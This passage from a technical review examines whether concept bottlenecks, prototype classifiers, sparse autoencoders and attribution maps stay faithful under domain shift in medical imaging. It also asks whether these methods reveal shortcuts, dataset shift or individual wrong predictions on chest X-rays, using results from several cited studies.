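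These gains are large, but they come from the whole design. KnoBo's concept classifiers learned from additional images and reports, where the link between group and diagnosis may not hold. That alone could make a model more robust, even if some of its scores didn't measure the concepts they were named after.

The backbone also limits what a bottleneck can do. If the features don't encode haziness in the lung, the logistic regression will rely on whatever accompanies it in the reports. Yang and colleagues argue that standard architectures suit medical images poorly. They found that a linear classifier on an untrained vision transformer's features beat one on raw pixels by 14.7% for photographs but did worse for X-rays and skin lesions. Because the transformer was untrained, we can infer little from this about which medical concepts a backbone trained on photographs encodes.

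### Do the concept scores leak?

A common objection to concept bottlenecks is that the scores can carry information other than the concept. Suppose the score for ground-glass opacity is 0.61 on X-rays from one hospital and 0.64 on those from another. Both mean "probably present", but a final layer with a weight of 100 and an offset of −62.5 turns them into −1.5 and +1.5. The diagnosis then depends on the hospital, although the opacity would still appear in the explanation as the reason.

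KnoBo's penalty would not prevent this if opacity is supposed to count in favor of the disease, because tanh(100) is practically 1, which is the penalty's target. More concepts allow more leakage. The log odds of each KnoBo concept are a weighted sum of the backbone's features, so with as many independent concepts as features, one could reconstruct the feature vector from the scores.

One response is to round each score to 0 or 1. In the example, both hospitals' X-rays would get a 1 and the difference would disappear. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, and 20 yes-or-no answers still have more than a million combinations, some of which could identify a hospital.

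Another approach is to train the concept classifiers without the diagnoses, as KnoBo does. Training then doesn't directly reward them for encoding the diagnosis, but their outputs may still carry differences between hospitals that the final layer can use.

An expert can also test for leakage by changing one concept score by hand and checking whether the diagnosis responds sensibly. In the example, changing the opacity score from 0.64 to 0 would lower the diagnostic score by 64 points, which would be reason to suspect leakage. Another test is to replace the named concepts with the same number of random directions. If accuracy hardly changes, it depends little on the named concepts.

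The reversed test is the best evidence against leakage in KnoBo's case. If KnoBo's scores had carried much information about a patient's sex or hospital, it should have failed the test much as the other models did. The scores therefore probably leaked little of that information, but the test doesn't establish that each score measures its named concept.

### Comparing an image with stored examples

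A prototype classifier doesn't need named concepts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes a network that matches parts of a new image to similar stored parts of training images. The network uses a weighted sum of the similarities to choose the class, and the explanation consists of the stored parts and their weighted similarities.

Training such a network can reduce accuracy. Boubekki and Clemmensen found that ProtoPNet, a network of this kind, classified 66.4% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 79.1% for an ordinary ResNet-34. When they trained the ResNet-34 in the usual way and computed prototypes from its features afterwards, accuracy was 78.6%.

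Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2023), in *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms*, skip training the backbone on the new images as well. Their framework, IDEAL, uses frozen features in three steps:

1. Divide each class's training images into groups with similar features, using the k-means method.
2. Store one prototype per group, either the average of the group's features or the real image closest to that average.
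3. Give a new image the class of its nearest prototype.

An average is usually more accurate, but it isn't an image, so there is no single picture to show a user. The table compares both versions with a linear probe. ViT and ViT-L are a medium and a large vision transformer pretrained on photographs. EuroSAT contains satellite images, and the other datasets contain ordinary photographs.

| Dataset | Linear probe, ViT | Averages, ViT | Averages, ViT-L | Real images, ViT-L |
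|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Pets | 94.4% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 96.3% | 94.5% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 82.8% | 79.1% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 95.2% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 84.0% |

On the satellite images of EuroSAT, prototypes were 3.9 percentage points less accurate than the linear probe, and using real images instead of averages lowered accuracy by another 5.0 points on ViT-L. The domain can't be the only cause of the loss, since prototypes were also 3.7 points less accurate than the probe on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes to EuroSAT's ten. Still, the larger backbone improved the accuracy of averaged prototypes on every set of photographs but reduced it on EuroSAT.

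Prototypes have the same weakness as the clothing searches, because ordinary distance weights every feature equally. Suppose a lesion image has the features (1, 5), where the first number indicates disease and the second brightness. A stored lesion at (1, 8) is 3 units away, but a stored healthy image at (0, 5) is only 1 unit away. The nearest example is therefore the healthy image, which looks similar because it is equally bright.

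### Prototypes on endoscopy images

Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) provide the clearest evidence of this problem in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*. They used two small vision transformers with the same architecture and self-supervised training method, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other on a large collection of endoscopy images. They froze both and gave four classifiers the same features.

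Two of the classifiers use prototypes. One labels each of an image's 196 patches by its nearest prototypes. The other rates each patch's similarity to the prototypes as low, medium or high and applies rules such as "if the patch is highly similar to this abnormal prototype, call it abnormal". All four classifiers then label the image by a vote among its patches.

The table gives AUROC for telling normal from abnormal images in Kvasir-v2, and the Dice overlap score for outlining polyps in Kvasir-SEG.

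| Classifier | Kvasir-v2, ImageNet | Kvasir-v2, endoscopy | Kvasir-SEG, ImageNet | Kvasir-SEG, endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Linear probe | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Prototype rules | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Nearest prototypes | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

On Kvasir-v2, the linear probe scored 0.03 lower with ImageNet pretraining, and the nearest-prototype classifier scored 0.14 lower. The support vector machine's score did not drop, so the ImageNet features did separate normal from abnormal images. The polyp results suggest a different problem, because even the support vector machine did much worse with ImageNet features. Those features probably contain less of the detail needed to outline a polyp, and comparing them in another way may not recover it.

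The effect didn't hold on a third dataset, of images from swallowed capsule cameras, where nearest prototypes scored 0.76 with ImageNet features and 0.79 with endoscopy features.

Even with good features, an "abnormal" prototype may show healthy tissue, because every patch of an abnormal image was labelled "abnormal" in the classification tasks. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that this may bias the prototypes, and they have not yet tested the explanations with doctors. They also say that endoscopy pretraining tends to allow fewer and shorter rules, but they report the number of rules (35) only for the endoscopy backbone.

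### Frozen or fine-tuned prototypes?

Fine-tuning brings images of the same class closer together, which solves much of the distance problem. After Angelov and colleagues fine-tuned ViT on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, classification with k-means prototypes was 98.5% accurate, compared with 95.6% for frozen features. Using randomly chosen training images as prototypes gave 98.6%. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the prototypes were well chosen or that they represent the different kinds of image in a class.

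Fine-tuning can also lead a model to group images by a shortcut. To test this, Angelov and colleagues painted colored squares on the training photographs of three of five bird species. The test photographs had no squares. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Prototypes | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages, frozen features | 78.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| Averages, fine-tuned features | 73.2 | 67.2 | 66.6 |
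| Real images, frozen features | 64.1 | 67.7 | 82.9 |
| Real images, fine-tuned features | 71.0 | 69.0 | 74.0 |

When the training photographs were marked with squares, frozen ViT features were better than fine-tuned ones for both kinds of prototype. Without the squares, fine-tuned features were slightly better, so the squares account for the reversal. A later version of *IDEAL*, by Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, reports that fine-tuning had moved the marked training images further from the unmarked test images.

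The paper's table doesn't support its conclusion that fine-tuning gives consistently worse results when there is a shortcut. With the two older networks, frozen features lost their advantage over fine-tuned ones when the prototypes were real images, the version that a user can look at.

Showing a user only the nearest picture can also make a decision look more certain than it was. For one test photograph, the frozen ViT correctly chose "black-footed albatross" because the nearest prototype was of that species, at a distance of 39.120. A sooty albatross prototype was almost as near, at 39.138. Even the most distant prototype, an unrelated black bird called a groove-billed ani, was only 2% further away, at 39.925.

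### Many prototypes for the same prediction

Another approach is to treat each channel of a backbone as a property and show the training images that activate it most. In *EPIC*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues found that these images often had little in common, because one channel responds to a mixture of things. They measure a channel's purity at the position where it responds most strongly, dividing its value there by the length of the feature vector. If the vector is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and the purity of the second channel is 4/5 = 0.8.

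EPIC learns a matrix U that mixes the channels into purer ones. It changes the pooled features v into Uv and the classifier's weights A into AU⁻¹. The predictions stay the same because

(AU⁻¹)(Uv) = Av

So one classifier can have many sets of prototypes, all consistent with its predictions. Purity is a reasonable way to choose among them, but a perfectly pure channel might respond only to brightness. Borycki and colleagues tested the method only on photographs of birds, cars and ImageNet objects.

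### Sparse autoencoders under domain shift

A sparse autoencoder goes further and splits a backbone's features into many more directions, few of which are active for any one input. Its encoder turns the d features h into a longer list of activations z, mostly zeros. Its decoder rebuilds the features as

ĥ = Wz + b

Each column of W is a direction, and researchers usually name it after the inputs that activate it. Together the columns form a dictionary.

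A dictionary learned from photographs may lack directions that matter in X-rays. Lim and colleagues measure this by finding the main directions that a network's activations follow on new data and comparing them with the main directions in the dictionary. If Π_new and Π_dict are the matrices that project onto these two sets of directions, the gap is

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With a single direction on each side and an angle θ between them, Δ = √2 sin θ. At 30 degrees the gap is 0.71, and projecting the new activations onto the dictionary's direction loses sin² θ, or a quarter, of their energy. More generally, Lim and colleagues prove that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of Δ².

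The geometry-adaptive explainer rotates the dictionary toward the new directions and then refits it to the new activations. It does not change the encoder, so each input activates the same dictionary features as before. It needs no labels, and about 2,000 activation vectors are enough.

Their main experiments use language models, not image backbones. One tested GPT-2 on prompts designed to produce false answers. It used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. The normalized comprehensiveness score, based on how much the output drops when the most important features are removed, was 0.737 with the original dictionary, 0.963 after adapting it, and 0.528 with a new dictionary trained on the new data. On the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, adapting a sparse autoencoder raised the score by less than 0.005.

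Lim and colleagues call Δ the "faithfulness gap". The name is misleading because Δ can reach zero while the explanation gets worse. Rotation without refitting reduced Δ from 7.63 to 0, but the score on the GPT-2 test fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

Adaptation can also change what a feature appears to do. With the original dictionary, the three most important features for a prompt whose next word was "American" together favored unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55. After adaptation, the same features with the same activations favored nationalities by 1.39. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the activations doesn't guarantee a feature keeps its meaning. If someone adapted a dictionary from photographs to X-rays in this way, a radiologist would need to recheck the old feature names.

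## Can an explanation reveal that transfer has failed?

Explanations can help confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects, and a change in a network's attributions can show that new images differ from the old ones. But explanations are poor at identifying individual wrong predictions. On chest X-rays from three sites, two networks' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the plausibility of their explanation maps did.

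People also hope that a doctor who sees a heat map centered on the patient's shoulder will realize that the evidence for "pneumonia" came from the wrong place, and disregard the answer. Abuzeid, El-Bana and Al-Kabbany (2025) argue that solving the problem of domain shift in medical imaging requires explanations as well as performance figures. But finding a shortcut in a model, noticing that a whole set of images has changed, and catching one wrong prediction are different tasks. A developer can spend weeks looking for a shortcut, using any images that seem useful, while a doctor has to judge one prediction from one map.

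### Shortcuts that someone suspects

Explanations have exposed shortcuts that networks had learned. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) recounts a well-known case in which LIME showed that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them. Maps also highlighted the faces and hairstyles in Selvaraju and colleagues' pictures of doctors and nurses, and the metal token in the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied. In each case the cue was visible, occupied a definite part of the image, and was easy to recognize as irrelevant.

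Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect contrast and grain everywhere, including over the bone, so a map that accurately shows which regions the network used might still look reasonable.

Adebayo and colleagues tested detection under controlled conditions by training networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured the percentage that switched to the cue's class. A network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

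The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical, and two random images score close to 0.

| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
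| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether the network used it or ignored it. For the input gradient on dogs, the normal network's maps matched the tag better than those of the network that relied on it. Some of the similarity may come from the dark areas that most maps share, but the comparison between the two networks is still discouraging. A bright tag on a map justifies little more than removing the tag and measuring the score again.

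TCAV's concept scores were less prone to false alarms. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts by name, and it didn't falsely detect this reliance in a normal network. Neither TCAV nor the attribution maps reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A user who doesn't know about the tag may only inspect images without one, so Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on untagged images. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the shortcut.

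This conclusion is probably right, but the low similarities don't support it very directly. On the paper's own scale, similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak, so most of the maps did change. But a change is hard to interpret, because two networks trained in the same way can also have quite different maps, as Arun and colleagues found with SmoothGrad on collapsed lungs. A hospital that buys one classifier also has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

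*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. The score could help researchers choose a method, but a statistical difference between the explanations of good and bad models is only useful to a person who can recognize it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the most influential training images. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

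Without a warning, people gave the classifier with a shortcut a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions, and 3 with any of the three explanations. Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because participants didn't clearly reject the classifier, which is fair if the aim is to stop a bad model from being used. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating by a point while leaving the normal classifier at 4, so these two explanations were of some use. The training images lowered both ratings to 3, which looks more like general doubt.

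Among participants who had been warned what kind of problem to look for, only those shown TCAV scores rejected the bad classifier, with a median rating of 2. Those shown SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 3.

### Noticing that the images have changed

A hospital can collect attributions for thousands of X-rays without any labels and compare them with attributions from the training hospital. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple argument for doing this with Shapley values, which add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction:

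Σ_j S_j(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

If two inputs have different predictions, their attributions have different sums, so at least one attribution must differ. Grad-CAM does not guarantee such a difference, because it discards negative values.

Attributions can also change while the distribution of predictions stays the same. Suppose a model adds two inputs, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The predictions still lie between 1 and 3 with the same distribution, so monitoring only the predictions would not reveal the change. But the average contribution of x₁ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and that of x₂ falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

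The model in this example may still be accurate. In the version in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), the correct answer is still the sum of the two inputs plus some noise, so the swap doesn't make the model less accurate. An alarm based on attributions would detect a real change in the data but wrongly suggest that the model had failed.

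Comparing the inputs directly would also have detected the swap. Attributions have the advantage of excluding changes that don't affect the model, unlike Stacke and colleagues' measure of the shift between scanners. For a linear probe, a feature with a weight of 0 gets an attribution of 0 however much it changes.

Concept shift is a change in which label is correct for the same image. If doctors at a new hospital call more cases "pneumonia", the model still gives the same X-ray the same score and explanation map, but its answer may now be wrong. No method that uses only the model and the image can detect this change.

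*GAIA* (2023) looks for unusual attributions in single images. It calculates the gradients of the class scores with respect to the network's feature maps, measures how abnormal they are, and combines the results into one number, which is meant to identify images unlike the training data. A network is more likely to misclassify such images, but it can still classify an unusual X-ray correctly or an ordinary one wrongly.

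### Chest X-rays from three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether explanations change at a new hospital and whether they identify errors there. They fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16, on the NIH's chest X-rays. The test set had 21,834 X-rays from other NIH patients, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made one decision per finding on each X-ray, for up to 12 findings, which gives 303,768 decisions.

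The networks ranked patients fairly well at the new sites. DenseNet-121's average AUROC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford on the findings the two share, and rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi on those that could be compared. The cutoffs transferred much worse. With the cutoff chosen at the NIH, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of edema cases there but only one of 121 (0.8%) at Stanford, where the ViT detected none.

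No attribution map can reveal that the decision cutoff is wrong for the new kind of image. The cutoff isn't part of the class score, so moving it changes the decisions without changing any map.

To measure how plausible a map was, the researchers used anatomical enrichment. They outlined a region R around the lungs and heart on each X-ray and calculated

E = (share of the attribution inside R) / (share of the image that R covers)

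If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. An evenly spread map scores 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, so that share varies. A map centered on a token in the corner would score well below 1, but a map centered on the wrong part of the lung could score as high as a map centered on the disease.

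The researchers fixed three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. For the same finding, enrichment is lower at a new hospital than at the NIH.
2. When a network reports a finding, enrichment is higher if the report is correct.
3. Adding enrichment to the network's confidence improves the detection of errors at a new hospital.

DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps were significantly less concentrated on the chest than at the NIH for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. For an enlarged heart, median enrichment fell from 1.94 at the NIH to 1.71 at Stanford. But the median over all findings hardly changed, because the hospitals had different mixes of findings, so a monitor that pooled the findings would have missed the drop.

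In Hanoi, the ViT's maps became less concentrated for four findings and more concentrated for two. DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated in Hanoi, although its AUROC was higher there than at the NIH. Better labels in Hanoi may account for the higher AUROC, but these results are not evidence that a shift in the maps meant worse predictions.

An explanation can also fail to reveal a problem. Chapagai and colleagues cite *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study by Mamun and colleagues, which found that the attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable on external chest X-rays while calibration got worse, meaning that the model's stated probabilities became less reliable. Checking whether the maps stayed on the lungs would not have revealed this.

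### Catching a wrong prediction

Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false positives, depending on the network and site, so a warning sign would have been useful. The table gives each measure's AUROC, with correct reports as the positive cases. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and its cutoff. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence and the agreement between predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image. The researchers fitted the detector on separate NIH patients.

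| Network and site | Enrichment | Confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Enrichment did about as well as guessing except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, and even there confidence did better. Adding enrichment to the detector never helped noticeably. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any site, for either reported or missed findings.

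Confidence was a modest but useful guide. If doctors in Hanoi had kept only the half of DenseNet-121's reports with the highest confidence, the share of false positives would have fallen from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment would have raised it slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the classifier was more confident. But a doctor can read the confidence directly, and can measure localization only if someone has already marked the disease, so this relationship doesn't make the map a useful check. Among the findings that Chapagai and colleagues' networks reported, enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence, so it could have added information about errors, but it did not.

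### Why a wrong answer can have a sensible map

A network predicts a finding when its score is high, and on a chest X-ray most of what can raise the score is in the chest. If a harmless shadow looks enough like a tumor, the network will predict a tumor and the map will highlight the shadow. The values in DenseNet-121's full class activation map add up to its score, apart from a constant, so a confident prediction requires strong evidence somewhere in the image, whether it is right or wrong.

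In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks, using Hanoi X-rays on which at least two of three radiologists had agreed about the location of a finding. Even when a network predicted the wrong disease, its maps concentrated on marked abnormalities more than expected by chance, by 9.8% overall.

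The maps were also often in the right place when a network missed a disease. For one of the three networks, a transformer fine-tuned with LoRA, the map was well placed in 51.4% of the misses, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. Even on correct predictions, at most 15.3% of the attribution fell inside the radiologists' boxes. Someone who accepted only predictions with well-placed maps would therefore accept some wrong predictions and reject some correct ones.

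Zain and colleagues chose which predictions to explain in a way that excluded collapsed lungs and two other important findings. One of their networks also narrowly failed a weight-randomization test, which makes its results less reliable. Still, those results agree with Chapagai and colleagues' much larger study, which measured plausibility differently.

### The reversal in Hanoi

Adding enrichment made DenseNet-121's error detector worse in Hanoi, even though enrichment alone was informative there. At the NIH, reports with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned a small negative weight for enrichment (−0.071). In Hanoi, such reports were more often right, and refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi gave a weight of +0.348.

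The change was smaller than "reversal" suggests, since enrichment alone was barely distinguishable from guessing at the NIH. But LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so the result wasn't specific to Grad-CAM. Refitting the detector with local labels didn't clearly help, as the gain in Hanoi was 0.009, with an interval that included zero.

Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the change came from the mix of findings. Within a single finding, enrichment predicted correctness little better than chance at both sites, with median scores of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Their tables suggest how the mix could produce the pooled result. DenseNet-121 reported "infiltration", a vague term for a hazy area in the lung, on 195 X-rays in Hanoi, but only 58 X-rays there had it, so at least 70% of those reports were wrong. Infiltration maps also have low enrichment. Maps of an enlarged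 heart have high enrichment, and this finding made up 15% of the reports in Hanoi compared with 3% at the NIH. If most of the enlarged-heart reports in Hanoi were right, enrichment would appear to predict correctness there when it actually indicated which finding the network had reported.

Differences in the labels could also have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports, while five radiologists agreed on each label in Hanoi. Some "false positives" in the NIH data are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of true positives. Better NIH labels might have made enrichment look more useful there. The X-ray views also differed, since all the Hanoi images were taken from back to front, but 38% of the NIH images were taken from front to back.

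### Where the maps did help

Enrichment was more informative about findings that the networks didn't report. When DenseNet-121 missed a finding, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when it was right to report nothing. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these as near misses, where there was evidence for the disease but not enough to pass the cutoff. At Stanford, treating high enrichment, rather than low, as the sign of an error scored 0.700 for detecting misses, about the same as confidence (0.697).

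With labels from Stanford, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the ViT. These are the largest gains in the study, but they come from an analysis the researchers added later, and the detector fitted at the NIH showed almost no gain. A hospital with enough labeled X-rays to obtain the gain could also use them to choose new cutoffs, which Chapagai and colleagues consider a better use. Software that draws heat maps only for reported findings would never show a doctor the maps for missed findings.

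Enrichment, E, is a crude summary of a map. It can't distinguish a tumor from a rib or an old scar, but a radiologist looking at the highlighted area might. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test this with radiologists, so their results don't rule it out. They cite a 2023 randomized study of clinicians in which explanations didn't offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.
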